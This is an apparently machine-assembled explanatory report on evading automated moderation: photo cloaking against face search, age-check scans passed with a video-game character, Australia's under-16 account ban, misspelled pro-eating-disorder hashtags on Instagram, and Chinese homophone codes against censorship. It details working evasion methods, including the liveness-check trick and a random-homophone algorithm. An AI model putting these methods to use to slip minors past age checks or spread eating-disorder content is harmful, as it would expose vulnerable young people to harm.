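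All these tests used tidy collections of celebrity photographs, and none used Clearview's own system. They also assumed that every stored picture of the user was altered, which is true of hardly anyone. A single unaltered photograph was enough to break the protection. An operator could also ignore everything posted since the tools came out and match people against older pictures. Many adults already have such pictures online, so even a perfect tool could not protect them from this.

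### The makers' answer

The Chicago team had never promised permanent protection. Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion that this proposed system is itself future-proof". Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, said in Capetowner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020) that "Our goal is to make Clearview go away", but he also told UChicago CS that Fawkes "evens the playing field just a little bit" by making unauthorised recognition harder and more expensive.

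Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had replied that the tool came too late and that the company could train on cloaked pictures. Zhao answered that such training would corrupt the model, because Clearview wouldn't know which pictures were cloaked, and that users' cloaked photographs would in time outnumber their old ones. The later experiments count against both of Zhao's points. An operator can make its own cloaked pictures from known originals, and a search for the nearest stored vector needs only one uncloaked photograph of a person, however many cloaked ones are also stored.

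The case for temporary protection is better. It could help someone who mainly fears being identified this month, and an operator might not bother to respond while few people use the tool. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that false confidence in the software will lead cautious people to put their faces online when they would otherwise have posted nothing.

Emily Wenger, who led the Fawkes project with Shan, accepted much of the criticism in a later survey. Wenger and colleagues wrote that an operator can keep trying to defeat the alterations in a stored photograph and needs to succeed only once. They thought social networks could protect people better than individuals could protect themselves, by altering everyone's pictures, including those posted by friends, and by making pictures harder to copy in bulk. They also warned that a tool that makes the system misidentify its user could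 lead police to an innocent person.

Wenger still saw a use for the tools alongside regulation, because the law will never fully match what people want. "Let's give people some power that they didn't have before," she said in an interview quoted by UChicago CS. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* demonstrates Fawkes on Windows 11, which was released after the 2021 critique, so people have kept taking up the tool.

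### Newer tools

Researchers have since tried to make the alterations look more natural, take less work and be harder to undo. *Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide the changes in digital make-up that an authorised system can remove. The researchers designed it on three networks at a time and tested it on a fourth. On average, the fourth network took the altered face for the intended other person 66.9% of the time on one set of photographs and 88.9% on another. Results on the first set ranged from 31.0% to 93.4%. The papers cited for the four networks date from 2015 to 2019, so success against them is weak evidence that the method would work on newer ones.

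*Protego* (2025) targets face search databases. It learns one alteration for each user and adjusts it to fit the pose and expression in every new photograph. It also covers cases where the picture used for the search has been altered too, which its developers consider more realistic. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of the user. It generates synthetic pictures of the same face, learns an alteration from them and applies it to all the user's later photographs. Its developers report that it worked on three collections of faces and ten recognition models in a comparison with 29 other methods. Reusing one alteration saves computing but loses the variety that, according to Shan and colleagues, makes cloaks harder to detect and remove.

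*Unlearnable Faces* (2026) reports that converting a picture to greyscale, compressing it or resizing it removes much of the protection that earlier methods gave. The Chicago team, however, had found that compression harmed ordinary recognition more than it harmed their cloaks. *Unlearnable Faces* attributes the resizing problem to the way operators extract faces from pictures, and its method is meant to survive that step.

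*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) addresses the problem of an operator whose system changes over time. This matches the 2021 objection more closely than a test on a fixed set of models does, because even ten varied models from 2026 can't represent whatever an operator installs in 2030. A better test would keep a set of altered photographs and run each year's new models on them, as Petrelli and colleagues did with their videos of disguises.

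### Deleting the stored copy

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need legislation rather than better alterations. A law that makes an operator delete its pictures would deal with the problem directly, because a new model can't search a photograph the operator no longer has.

Clearview is fighting a fine from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argues that its technology doesn't monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Vlačihová calls the company a test of whether Europe can enforce its data protection law, and says the test is going badly so far. The US government is still a customer. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*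 that the Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations, months after it had begun using the system.

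## Children and face scans that estimate age

Clearview's software is designed to identify people. Since 2025, laws in Britain and Australia have led websites and apps to use face software to estimate people's ages and keep children out. People fooled it with make-up, borrowed documents and a video-game character, and stories about this soon followed. But about half of the Australian children who kept their accounts said they still had them because nobody had checked their age.

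### Guessing an age from a face

Facial age estimation begins much like face recognition. The software finds a face, and a neural network turns it into numbers. Developers train this network on photographs of people whose ages they know, so it estimates an age instead of matching the face to a stored one. The operator lets the user in if the estimate is above a threshold. The system needs no database of faces, and the whole scan can run on the user's phone.

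People can escape face recognition by covering their faces, but age-check software lets nobody in until it has scanned a face. An evader therefore has to present one that looks old enough. Any adult's face will do, which makes this easier than impersonating a particular person.

The software also lets children in when nobody is trying to fool it, since many 15-year-olds look 16. To illustrate what happens near a legal limit of 16, suppose its estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within two years of the true age. These figures are invented.

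| True age | Share who pass, threshold 16 | Share who pass, threshold 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% | 1% |
| 15 | 31% | 7% |
| 17 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% |

With the threshold at the legal limit, the scan lets in almost a third of 15-year-olds and turns away almost a third of 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 18 stops most of the 15-year-olds but also turns away most 17-year-olds and some adults, who then have to prove their age another way.

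Allowing repeated attempts weakens the check. If a 15-year-old has a 31% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%. Real attempts with the same face are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, though a change of light or expression can still shift an estimate. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, found that some platforms let children under 16 repeat the same check until it estimated their age as 16 or over.

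A liveness check separately tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Without one, a photograph of an adult would be enough to pass the age scan. The simplest kind requires a movement, such as blinking or opening the mouth, that a printed photograph can't make. This shows only that the face in the picture can move, so stricter kinds may look for depth or for signs that the camera is pointing at a screen.

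### A video-game character in Britain

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, was testing face scans in some regions by April 2025. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* (2025) that he looked forward to "all the videos of people hacking this system using various disguises". Such videos appeared about three months later.

Discord introduced age checks for British users on 21 July 2025, according to PCrisk (2026). The age-check requirements of Britain's Online Safety Act came fully into force for adult content on 25 July. Discord's supplier, k-ID, let users scan either their face or an identity document.

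The first known report of a way round the face scan came that same Friday morning. The Verge's *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated* credits it to Dany Sterkhov, who pointed out that the scan would accept Sam Porter Bridges, the hero of the game *Death Stranding*, as an adult. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, says the first posts appeared a few hours after the law took effect. Staff at PC Gamer saw Sterkhov's post on X, tried the trick in about thirty seconds, and published their result the same day in *Brits can get around Discord's age verification*.

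The Verge reported on Monday 28 July that players had kept using the character all weekend. Its reporter Tom Warren had also got past Reddit's check. The photography site PetaPixel then covered it in *People Are Using a Video Game Photo Mode*. The news spread from a single post to the general technology press in one weekend, whereas news of CV Dazzle took more than three years to get from an art magazine to the *New York Times*.

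The trick worked because k-ID's liveness check asked users to open and close their mouths, and the game has a character whose expression players can change. PC Gamer thought the check would have stopped a still picture of the same character on a magazine cover. Other face scans may be stricter. PetaPixel reports that the character did not fool Yoti, which the social network Bluesky uses for face scans.

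Two outlets tried the method on the live service and, as Gizmodo notes, both confirmed that it worked, which is better evidence than most evasions have. But the testers were adults, and nobody counted how many children copied them. Some adults also had reason to use it, since it let them enter an adult channel without showing their face to a company they didn't trust. The game character may not have been an important way round the law, because anyone in Britain could also use a VPN, a service that makes an internet connection appear to come from another country, and PetaPixel mentions a surge in subscriptions.

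Discord said that k-ID did not permanently store video selfies or documents after confirming a user's age. PC Gamer pointed out that k-ID therefore had no record to show who had used the game character. Evaders are much better off here than with a face search engine, which keeps its pictures. Someone who passed an age check on the first day keeps access unless the operator makes everyone repeat the check.

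Neither company appears to have announced a date on which its scan stopped accepting the character, so it is hard to say how long a fix took, or whether there was one. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says that Discord will offer more ways to verify, including credit cards, publish a list of its suppliers, and work only with suppliers whose age estimation runs entirely on the user's device. PCrisk adds that Discord was testing new methods in Australia and Brazil between June and August 2026. These changes mostly respond to worries about privacy. The device rule may make faked scans harder to investigate, because the evidence never leaves the user's phone.

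### How many Australian children stayed

Australia went further than Britain. Since 10 December 2025, services including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The rule applies only to accounts, so a 12-year-old can still legally watch YouTube without logging in.

Mediaweek (2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by the start of March. The regulator stressed that these were accounts, not people. A child who had accounts removed or restricted on five services is counted five times, and the total doesn't show whether children opened new accounts afterwards.

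eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), a study with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner, provides a better measure. It recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 for a survey just before the rule began. Its comparison over time uses only the 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both that survey and another in March and April 2026.

The share with an account on at least one restricted service fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a service in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The table shows the changes for the main groups.

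| Before the rule | Three months after | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | Had an account | 37% |
| Had an account | Used a restricted service without one | 10% |
| Had an account | Did not use one | 3% |
| Had no account | Had an account | 5% |
| Used a restricted service without an account | Same | 20% |
| Did not use one | Same | 7% |

News reports have turned results like these into figures that seem to contradict each other. The share of all surveyed children with accounts fell by ten percentage points, which is about 20% of its original level. Of the children who had accounts before the rule, 37 out of every 52, or about 70%, still had one three months later. The 20% and 70% don't add up to 100% because some children who had no account before the rule got one afterwards.

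The regulator's earlier figures are harder to compare because they came from parents. eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in January and February about the accounts their children had before and after the rule began. But in the later study, 33.3% of the parents whose children had used social media in the past month didn't know about it, up from 23.3% before the rule. If parents lose track of some accounts while platforms close others, a survey of parents will show a larger fall than a survey of children.

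ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the government's March research found seven in ten underage children still had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. The figure must refer only to children who already had accounts, since only 42% of all the children in the regulator's study had one.

The Molly Rose Foundation's *Australia’s social media ban* (2026) reports a similar result from an outside survey, in which an online youth panel questioned 1,050 children aged 12 to 15 in March. Of those who had accounts before the rule, 61% could still use at least one, and TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had each kept just over half of their young users. The regulator that enforces the ban found an even higher share of children keeping accounts. This matters because readers might suspect the foundation, a British suicide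 prevention charity that has warned Britain against rushing to copy the ban, of looking for evidence that it had failed.

Surveys that measure use rather than accounts also agree fairly well. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports 78%, from the research company Pureprofile, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* cites a study that found more than 85%. Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) cites data published in August showing that teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point.

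The share of children using messaging services every day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. More children also used Pinterest and Reddit; of the two, the rule covered only Reddit. eSafety cautions that some of the movement between platforms may be ordinary fluctuation.

### Ways of keeping an account

In the regulator's study, the 357 children who still had accounts were also asked why. They could give more than one reason, so the percentages add up to about 151%. The last column is an interpretation of each answer and was not part of the survey.

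| Reason | Share | What happened to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% | It never ran |
| Account gave an age of 16 or above | 37.1% | It probably never ran |
| Platform's check got the age wrong | 18.2% | It ran and made an error |
| Another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% | The child defeated it |
| Parents helped | 10.9% | Unclear |
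| Opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | The removal did not last |
| Used a VPN | 7.4% | The child avoided it |
| Parents reported the account, but the platform left it up | 4.1% | The platform did not act |
| Appealed and got the account back | 2.5% | The platform reversed it |

The most common answer, which applied to half of these children, involved no evasion. They had done nothing, and at least one of their platforms had not asked them to do anything. This reason was most common among YouTube account holders, at 48.7%, and least common among Facebook account holders, at 28.2%. One parent said a daughter's accounts had stayed active even though they had listed her real date of birth from the start.

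eSafety treats false birth dates as the most notable way children got round the rule. Some children presumably did change their date of birth because of the new law, but the survey can't separate them from those who had lied years earlier to meet the old minimum age, commonly 13 on social networks. A ten-year-old who claimed to be 13 in 2022 would have had a listed age of 16 by the end of 2025 without touching the account again. In either case, relying on the listed age was the platforms' failure, because the regulator had told them in advance that an age supplied by the user would not be enough by itself.

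Few of the children used a disguise, though the exact number is unknown. The survey combined make-up tricks and the use of other people's documents in a single answer, which about 43 children chose. Some of them may have used only an older relative's licence. The survey also has no separate count of children who got an adult to sit in front of the camera, which could fall under this answer or under help from parents.

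Simple errors by the scans were more common than disguise. One parent told the researchers that a face scan had estimated that their children, aged 13 and 15, were both over 16. With the invented errors in the earlier example, a scan that accurate on average would pass a given 13-year-old only about 7% of the time, so the real software's errors may vary more widely. This is only one family, though, and families whose children passed have more reason to mention it.

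Pureprofile's survey helps to distinguish missing age checks from ineffective ones. Only 31% of the children had ever had their face scanned for age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. So for every 100 children, 69 never faced a scan, about 15 said they passed one, and about 16 did not. The larger problem by far was that most children were never scanned, but a scan that nearly half of those tested say they passed is also a poor barrier. The figures don't show how many of the 15 did anything to look older.

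Children had little reason to disguise themselves because, according to eSafety, keeping an account was so easy that few of them needed a workaround. The low number of disguises therefore doesn't show that the scans are hard to fool. If every platform scanned every user, many more children would presumably experiment with make-up, and a method that worked could spread quickly, as one did among British game players.

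### Why nobody asked

Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety commissioner, wrote that "the primary reason" for the modest results appeared to be ineffective age checks by platforms, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. In *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, eSafety acknowledged large removals and clearer ways to report underage users, but said major gaps remained at Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The March report also criticised messages on some platforms that encouraged users to try an age check even after they had declared an age under 16. The check could then wrongly classify a child who had told the truth as 16 or older.

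Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it is complying. Stanciuc reports that by August the company had removed access to more than 750,000 Australian accounts it judged to belong to children under 16. Its software searches posts, profiles and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades.

This method may explain why so many children were never checked. If a platform demands proof of age only from accounts that look suspicious, it is unlikely to ask a child who posts nothing. The lightweight first filter in TikTok's video moderation creates the same weakness.

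A platform could close the gap by checking everybody, but then adults would have to show their faces or documents too. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, objects in an interview quoted by PetaPixel that age checks make it harder for people to read anonymously, including material that adults have every right to see. Platforms also have a commercial reason not to check too thoroughly, because they lose a user each time they find a child. Makers of face recognition software had the opposite incentive when masks became common in 2020, and they improved their software within months.

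Meta would rather have a single age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, so that one check would cover every app on the phone. This would also move the work and the blame to companies such as Apple and Google, and a 14-year-old whom the check mistook for 17 would get a 17-year-old's access in every app.

The regulator opened investigations into the five services in March 2026 and expected to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. To press platforms to act, the government announced on 29 June that it would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence from platforms, app stores and age-check suppliers, as AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports. The social network X objected that the changes would force anyone "affiliated" with it to hand over documents.

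By October the regulator could also question current and former employees, and the maximum penalty had risen to A$109.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026). The November report from ABC News still gives the old maximum. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said on 20 October that the regulator was using its new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services. The regulator had not yet filed a case, more than ten months after the rule began.

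The High Court may overturn the ban. In early November it heard two challenges, one from Reddit and one from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney group that argues the ban violates an implied constitutional right to political communication. Noah Jones joined the group's case as a plaintiff at 15 but later withdrew because of the possible legal costs. By the time of the hearing he had turned 16, so the ban no longer applied to him.

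## Misspelled hashtags in eating-disorder communities on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram blocked or restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, to try to stop people from using them to find posts. By late 2014, people had used at least 672 alternative spellings of 17 of these hashtags.

Pro-eating-disorder posts present an eating disorder as a way of life instead of an illness. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) traces the restrictions on them to a February 2012 exposé in the *Huffington Post*, after which other outlets criticised Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram for doing nothing. That April, Instagram blocked searches for tags including "thinspiration" and "proanorexia", according to TNW's *Instagram restricts ‘thinspiration’ hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012). Instagram also threatened to disable accounts that encouraged eating disorders, but exempted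 accounts about recovery.

### Following 17 tags

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied what people did next. Their title is itself a misspelling of a restricted tag, #thighgap. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, reused the data and explain how the first team collected it:

1. The researchers could not search for blocked tags, so they began with nine related tags that Instagram still allowed. They gathered posts for 30 days and listed the 222 most popular relevant tags.
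2. They removed ambiguous tags, such as #fat, and tags about recovery, which left 72.
3. They collected posts with those 72 tags and dropped any that also had a recovery tag. This gave them 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014.
4. They checked the 200 most popular tags by hand and found 17 that Instagram had blocked or placed behind a warning.
5. For each of the 17, they wrote a search pattern that matched similar spellings, then checked the matches by hand.

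The result was 672 variants, or about 40 for each restricted tag. About 2.4 million posts contained at least one of the original tags or variants.

Stewart and colleagues measured each variant's distance from the original hashtag by counting edits, meaning letters added, removed or replaced. #anarexia is one edit from #anorexia, and #anoreksya is three edits away because *x* becomes *k*, an *s* is added, and *i* becomes *y*.

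| Edits from the original | Number of variants | Original tags they came from | Share of posts with such a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 17 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 15 | 2.07% |
| 3 | 108 | 15 | 9.60% |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 10.4% |

The 41.1% figure greatly overstates the amount of evasion. Two of the three most common one-edit variants were #bulimic and #eatingdisorders, which are ordinary English and only one letter away from a restricted tag. Variants with more edits are better evidence of evasion, and they account for nearly all of the growth. Stewart and colleagues estimate that the odds of a post containing a four-edit variant multiplied by roughly six to eight each year, while the odds for one-edit variants fell slightly.

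More edits don't always make a word harder for a machine to catch. Three extra copies of a tag's last letter count as three edits, but a filter that collapses repeated letters removes them all at once. Other changes are harder to filter, because blocking every tag within one edit of #ana, a short form of "anorexia", would also block #anna and #any.

### What the ban changed

Chancellor and colleagues found that communities using the variants showed 15–30% more participation and support for eating disorders. Posts under the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of the study. Its full title includes the claim that banning words "makes it worse".

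The evidence that the ban caused the misspellings is fairly strong. Twitter did not restrict these tags, so Stewart and colleagues used it as a comparison. They found a variant in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of 4,043 tweets. After the ban, the share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram, with no significant change on Twitter. Only 23 of the tweets, or 0.6%, contained a variant more than one edit from the original. The Twitter sample is small and begins three months before the ban, so a modest change there could have gone undetected. Still, it's hard to see why Instagram users alone would have started misspelling these words if searches for them had still worked.

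It is much less clear that the ban made anyone worse. The comparison is between people who used variant spellings and people who didn't, and the most committed members had the most reason to learn the variants. They may have posted more, and about darker subjects, whichever tags they used. Stewart and colleagues allowed for such differences by comparing each member's posts with one another. In that comparison, posts with spellings further from the original got slightly more likes and no more comments. This suggests that much of the 15–30% gap came from who used the variants, although the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

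The data don't include posts that Instagram or their owners had deleted before late 2014. If Instagram deleted more posts under the original tags than under the variants, the variants' share would have risen even if nobody had switched. Instagram never published a full list of restricted tags, so the researchers estimated that the ban began on 1 April 2012, about three weeks before the announcement.

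### Newcomers with the strangest spellings

Stewart and colleagues found that people in their first ten weeks of posting used misspelled hashtags more often than longer-standing members, and that their misspellings were further from the original. Members drifted back towards standard spelling the longer they stayed, but new arrivals pushed the community as a whole further away from it.

The researchers offer three possible explanations. Newcomers may have used extreme spellings to show that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Or the apparent newcomers may have been people who came back under another name, and more cautious, after Instagram disabled their accounts. The data can't show which explanation is right, because it records only when an account first used one of the tags. The third matters most for judging the ban, since it would mean that Instagram's enforcement had led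 people to disguise their posts better.

### Posts with no hashtag at all

Studies that search by hashtag miss posts that have none, so Gerrard searched Instagram for accounts instead. The platform had blocked hashtag searches for "proana" and similar words, but it still returned accounts with those words in their names or profiles. She found 96 accounts this way, 74 of them public, and another 50 on Tumblr by following related topics. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts she examined, about 30%, had any hashtag.

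Members recognised one another by other signs, such as shorthand in their profiles and a certain style of photograph. Many also wrote that they were "not pro-anything", which Gerrard reads partly as a message to moderators. She took a long time to learn these signals, while a human moderator has only seconds to decide on a post.

Gerrard attributes the missing hashtags largely to people's awareness of moderation, but her figures give some reason to doubt this. Instagram blocked hashtags, and 35% of the posts there had a hashtag. Only 22% of the Tumblr posts had one, even though Tumblr blocked no searches and only showed a help message. Nobody counted how often these communities used hashtags before 2012, so some of them may never have used them much. Either way, most of their posts had no hashtag, so a list of banned hashtags could not have caught them.

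### Codes made of pictures and sound

Matching words is even less effective for moderating short videos. In *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026) describe videos in which the picture, the song and the caption are each harmless, and only the combination promotes an eating disorder. A system that scores each part separately may miss these videos. Suppose it scores the picture 0.2, the song 0.3 and the caption 0.1, and flags anything at 0.5 or above. It would not flag the video, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 would also flag every other video that uses the song.

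A multimodal classifier, which analyzes pictures, sound and text together, can in principle learn the combination, but its training examples go out of date because the meaning of a picture or song can change within months. Shaveet and colleagues point out that research on such posts can take more than a year or two to be published, by which time the community has moved on. They propose a dataset that stays open to new examples. People in recovery would submit videos that appear in their own feeds and explain the references, and clinicians would judge whether the meaning promotes a disorder.

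This is still a proposal with a prototype. The team has finished a smaller set of labelled TikTok videos, but it covers only one year. The paper reports no test of whether a classifier trained on either collection catches more. TikTok's two-stage filter already includes a multimodal model, but a video that uses a new code may never reach that model, and the published results include no separate figure for coded eating-disorder videos.

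### Whom a ban protects

A hashtag ban can be worthwhile even if the core community evades it. A girl who searches for "proanorexia" out of curiosity, or a recovering patient who taps the word in a caption, no longer gets a page of photographs. They would need to know a variant spelling to find the posts by hashtag. Gerrard considers hashtag bans ineffective against existing members, but thinks they were probably meant to protect outsiders.

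The finding that new members were using the most altered spellings within weeks seems to count against this, but the data includes only people who found the community. Anyone who searched, found nothing and lost interest left no post to collect, so the ban may have turned away a great many people or hardly any. Instagram could have used its search records to compare how many people with no earlier contact reached these posts before and after April 2012.

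The value of that protection depends on who is at risk. Health experts often say that such images contribute to eating disorders, according to TIME's *Instagram Bans Thinspo Content*. But the British eating disorder charity Beat says in *Harmful eating disorder content should be removed from social media* that exposure to the images does not cause an eating disorder but helps keep people ill who already have one. If Beat is right, the ban did little for people who were merely curious. It would still have helped patients who were trying to avoid the posts, but not those who were looking for them.

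The argument also assumes that people find posts by searching. Platforms also recommend posts, so a blocked search is a minor obstacle for people with eating disorders. Gerrard did not post, like anything or follow anyone, but after she browsed eating-disorder material, Pinterest emailed her more of it almost daily. When she followed the topic of bulimia on Tumblr, the site showed a message offering help and, just below it, an automated message that "all the best things about bulimia" would appear on her dashboard. An estimate cited by Shaveet and colleagues suggests that TikTok delivers more than 40 times as many eating-disorder videos to people with eating disorders as to others.

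### From blocked words to limited recommendations

Instagram was slow to deal with the variants. Five years after the ban, some obvious tags still showed images of emaciated women without a warning, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. The University of Sheffield's *Making social media platforms safer for people with eating disorders* credits Gerrard's research with prompting a BBC investigation in December 2018, after which Instagram banned more tags. Chancellor and colleagues had published their findings nearly three years earlier. The university also says the number of harmful posts fell, but it wrote this account for a national assessment of its influence, and the published version gives no figures.

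A longer list of banned hashtags has the same weakness as a short one. A University of Otago researcher who studied self-harm tags on Instagram concluded that they were evolving faster than moderators could track them. Facebook tried a rule that, as Adams describes it, covers images of protruding bones and similar features, but only when they appear with terms associated with eating disorders. The rule wouldn't cover someone who posts such an image without those terms, as most of the people in Gerrard's sample might have done.

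Platforms have therefore added measures that don't depend on catching every word. In 2016 the Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable but offering links to help organisations. Instagram later adopted something similar. Meta's *How We’re Supporting People Affected by Eating Disorders and Negative Body Image* (2021) says that people who search for related terms will see sources of help before the results. People can still find recovery posts this way, but they can also scroll past the message, and Meta gave no figures on how many use the help.

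Limiting recommendations goes further, because it can reduce the audience for a post that stays up. The University of Sheffield says Instagram worked with Gerrard to tighten its criteria for what it recommends. Beat's *Protecting people from eating disorder content* reports that in January 2024 Instagram and Facebook said they would hide harmful eating-disorder posts from under-18s, even when someone they follow shares them. Both measures still require the software to recognise the post, so a new code can defeat them as it would a ban.

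Under Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states, Instagram is this month introducing an optional feed for American teenagers that shows only accounts they follow, in order of posting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Because the feed has no recommendations, it can't show a teenager a stranger's coded video, even if no classifier detects the code. It still shows coded posts from accounts the teenager already follows, and she or a supervising parent has to turn it on.

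## Coded Chinese under censorship and platform moderation

Instagram users invented about 40 alternative spellings for each restricted hashtag. Written Chinese has far more ways to disguise a word, and people in China have used them for years to get around two overlapping systems of moderation. The government makes platforms remove political speech it forbids, and the platforms have their own rules about violence, sex, advertising and even mentions of competitors. Someone whose post disappears often can't tell which system was responsible.

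### One sound, many characters

A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable, and Chinese has far fewer syllables than characters. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) reports 12,166 characters but only 419 sounds, ignoring tone, in 11.7 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. On average, about 29 characters share each sound. A writer can therefore replace the characters of a banned word with others that sound the same. Readers recognize the original word by its sound, but a keyword filter compares characters and finds no match.

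The word for "harmonise", 和谐 (*héxié*), became slang for censorship, and people began writing it as 河蟹 (*héxiè*), "river crab". The most famous pun, the "grass mud horse" of early 2009, is an imaginary animal that looks like an alpaca. Its name, *cǎo ní mǎ*, differs only in tone from an obscene insult about somebody's mother. In a mock children's song, grass mud horses defeat the river crabs that invade their grassland, so a cheerful video about animals contained both an obscenity and a complaint about censorship. People still use such puns. Michigan Public's *Don't get 'river-crabbed!' How China is cracking down on punny dissent* (2024) describes a blogger's question about how to clean a flask, worded to sound like the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

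People can also split a character into its parts. 好 ("good") consists of 女 ("woman") and 子 ("child"), and a reader who sees the two side by side can recombine them. Others substitute characters that look similar. *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012) points out that such coinages make it even harder for software to tell where words begin and end, which is already difficult because Chinese has no spaces between words.

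Writers can also replace characters with Latin letters. Chinese children learn pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and many adults type with it, so most readers can recognise "j察" as 警察 (*jǐngchá*), "police". Weibo users also put their words into pictures, which a keyword filter can't read, according to earlier research cited in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022).

### Ai Fen's interview, March 2020

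In March 2020 the Chinese magazine *People* published an interview with Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital. She said her superiors had reprimanded her for alerting colleagues in December to a new virus. The interview was out by 10 March, when Xi Jinping toured Wuhan and, according to Brookings, online censors were on full alert.

Censors removed the interview from WeChat, China's main messaging app, and people began reposting disguised versions almost immediately. On 11 March, AFP's *Online Chinese users get creative skirting censors over virus whistleblower* (2020) listed versions that used deliberate typos, screenshots and Morse code. By 14 March, people had translated the interview into at least five languages and reformatted it in at least 22 ways, including emoji, Braille, song sheets and Elvish from *The Lord of the Rings*, according to the Taipei Times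 (2020).

A user going by Turtledove told Coda Story about rewriting the interview in characters from ancient bronzes and oracle bones. It got more than 40,000 views on WeChat in an hour before censors took it down. Few viewers could have read the script, which is about 3,000 years old. ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower* called the most creative reposts "more protest art than anything else" and raised the concern that they would end up as training data for future algorithms. Many more people presumably read the interview in the screenshots and the versions with typos.

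King-wa Fu, who studies Chinese media at the University of Hong Kong, told Coda Story that censors would catch the posts eventually but the disguises "increase the survival time of the article". Survival time is a sensible measure because readers who saw the interview within the hour could save it and pass it on in another form.

Evasion on this scale was new. *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013), a study of deleted Weibo posts, had found no arms race between evaders and censors. It concluded that a new code word used between two friends was a low priority for a company that had to satisfy the government without driving users away.

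### An experiment with random homophones

Five years before the Ai Fen reposts, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues had measured survival time in an experiment on Weibo. They wanted to fix a weakness of popular puns, which is that a censor can add them to the list of banned words. Their program chose a different homophone each time:

1. It took a censored word, such as 政府 (*zhèngfǔ*), "government", and listed the characters that share each syllable's sound.
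2. It combined these into candidate words and scored each one by adding up *p*(*c*₁) + *p*(*c*₂) and so on, where *p* is a character's percentile for frequency among characters with the same sound. This favoured characters that readers would know.
3. It picked one of the 20 highest-scoring candidates at random.

The program also shortened words of four or more characters. Long homophones hardly ever occur by chance, so a censor could ban them all without affecting innocent posts.

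From 12 new accounts, the team reposted 608 posts that Weibo had once censored, each of them twice, once in the original wording and once with homophones. They then checked every minute for 48 hours which posts were still visible.

| What happened | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Deleted while the account stayed open | 31 | 177 |
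| Vanished with a blocked or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

The deleted homophone posts had lasted 3.94 hours on average and the deleted originals 1.3 hours, which is the basis for the paper's claim that homophones make a post last three times as long. But this comparison leaves out every post that vanished with its account, including 195 of the 226 originals that disappeared, so the 1.3-hour average comes from only 31 posts. After two days, about 59% of the visible posts in each group were still there.

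The conditions were also easier than in real life. The new accounts had no followers, and many of the posts were about events that were long over. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that this is why Weibo left up more than half of the originals, all of which it had censored before.

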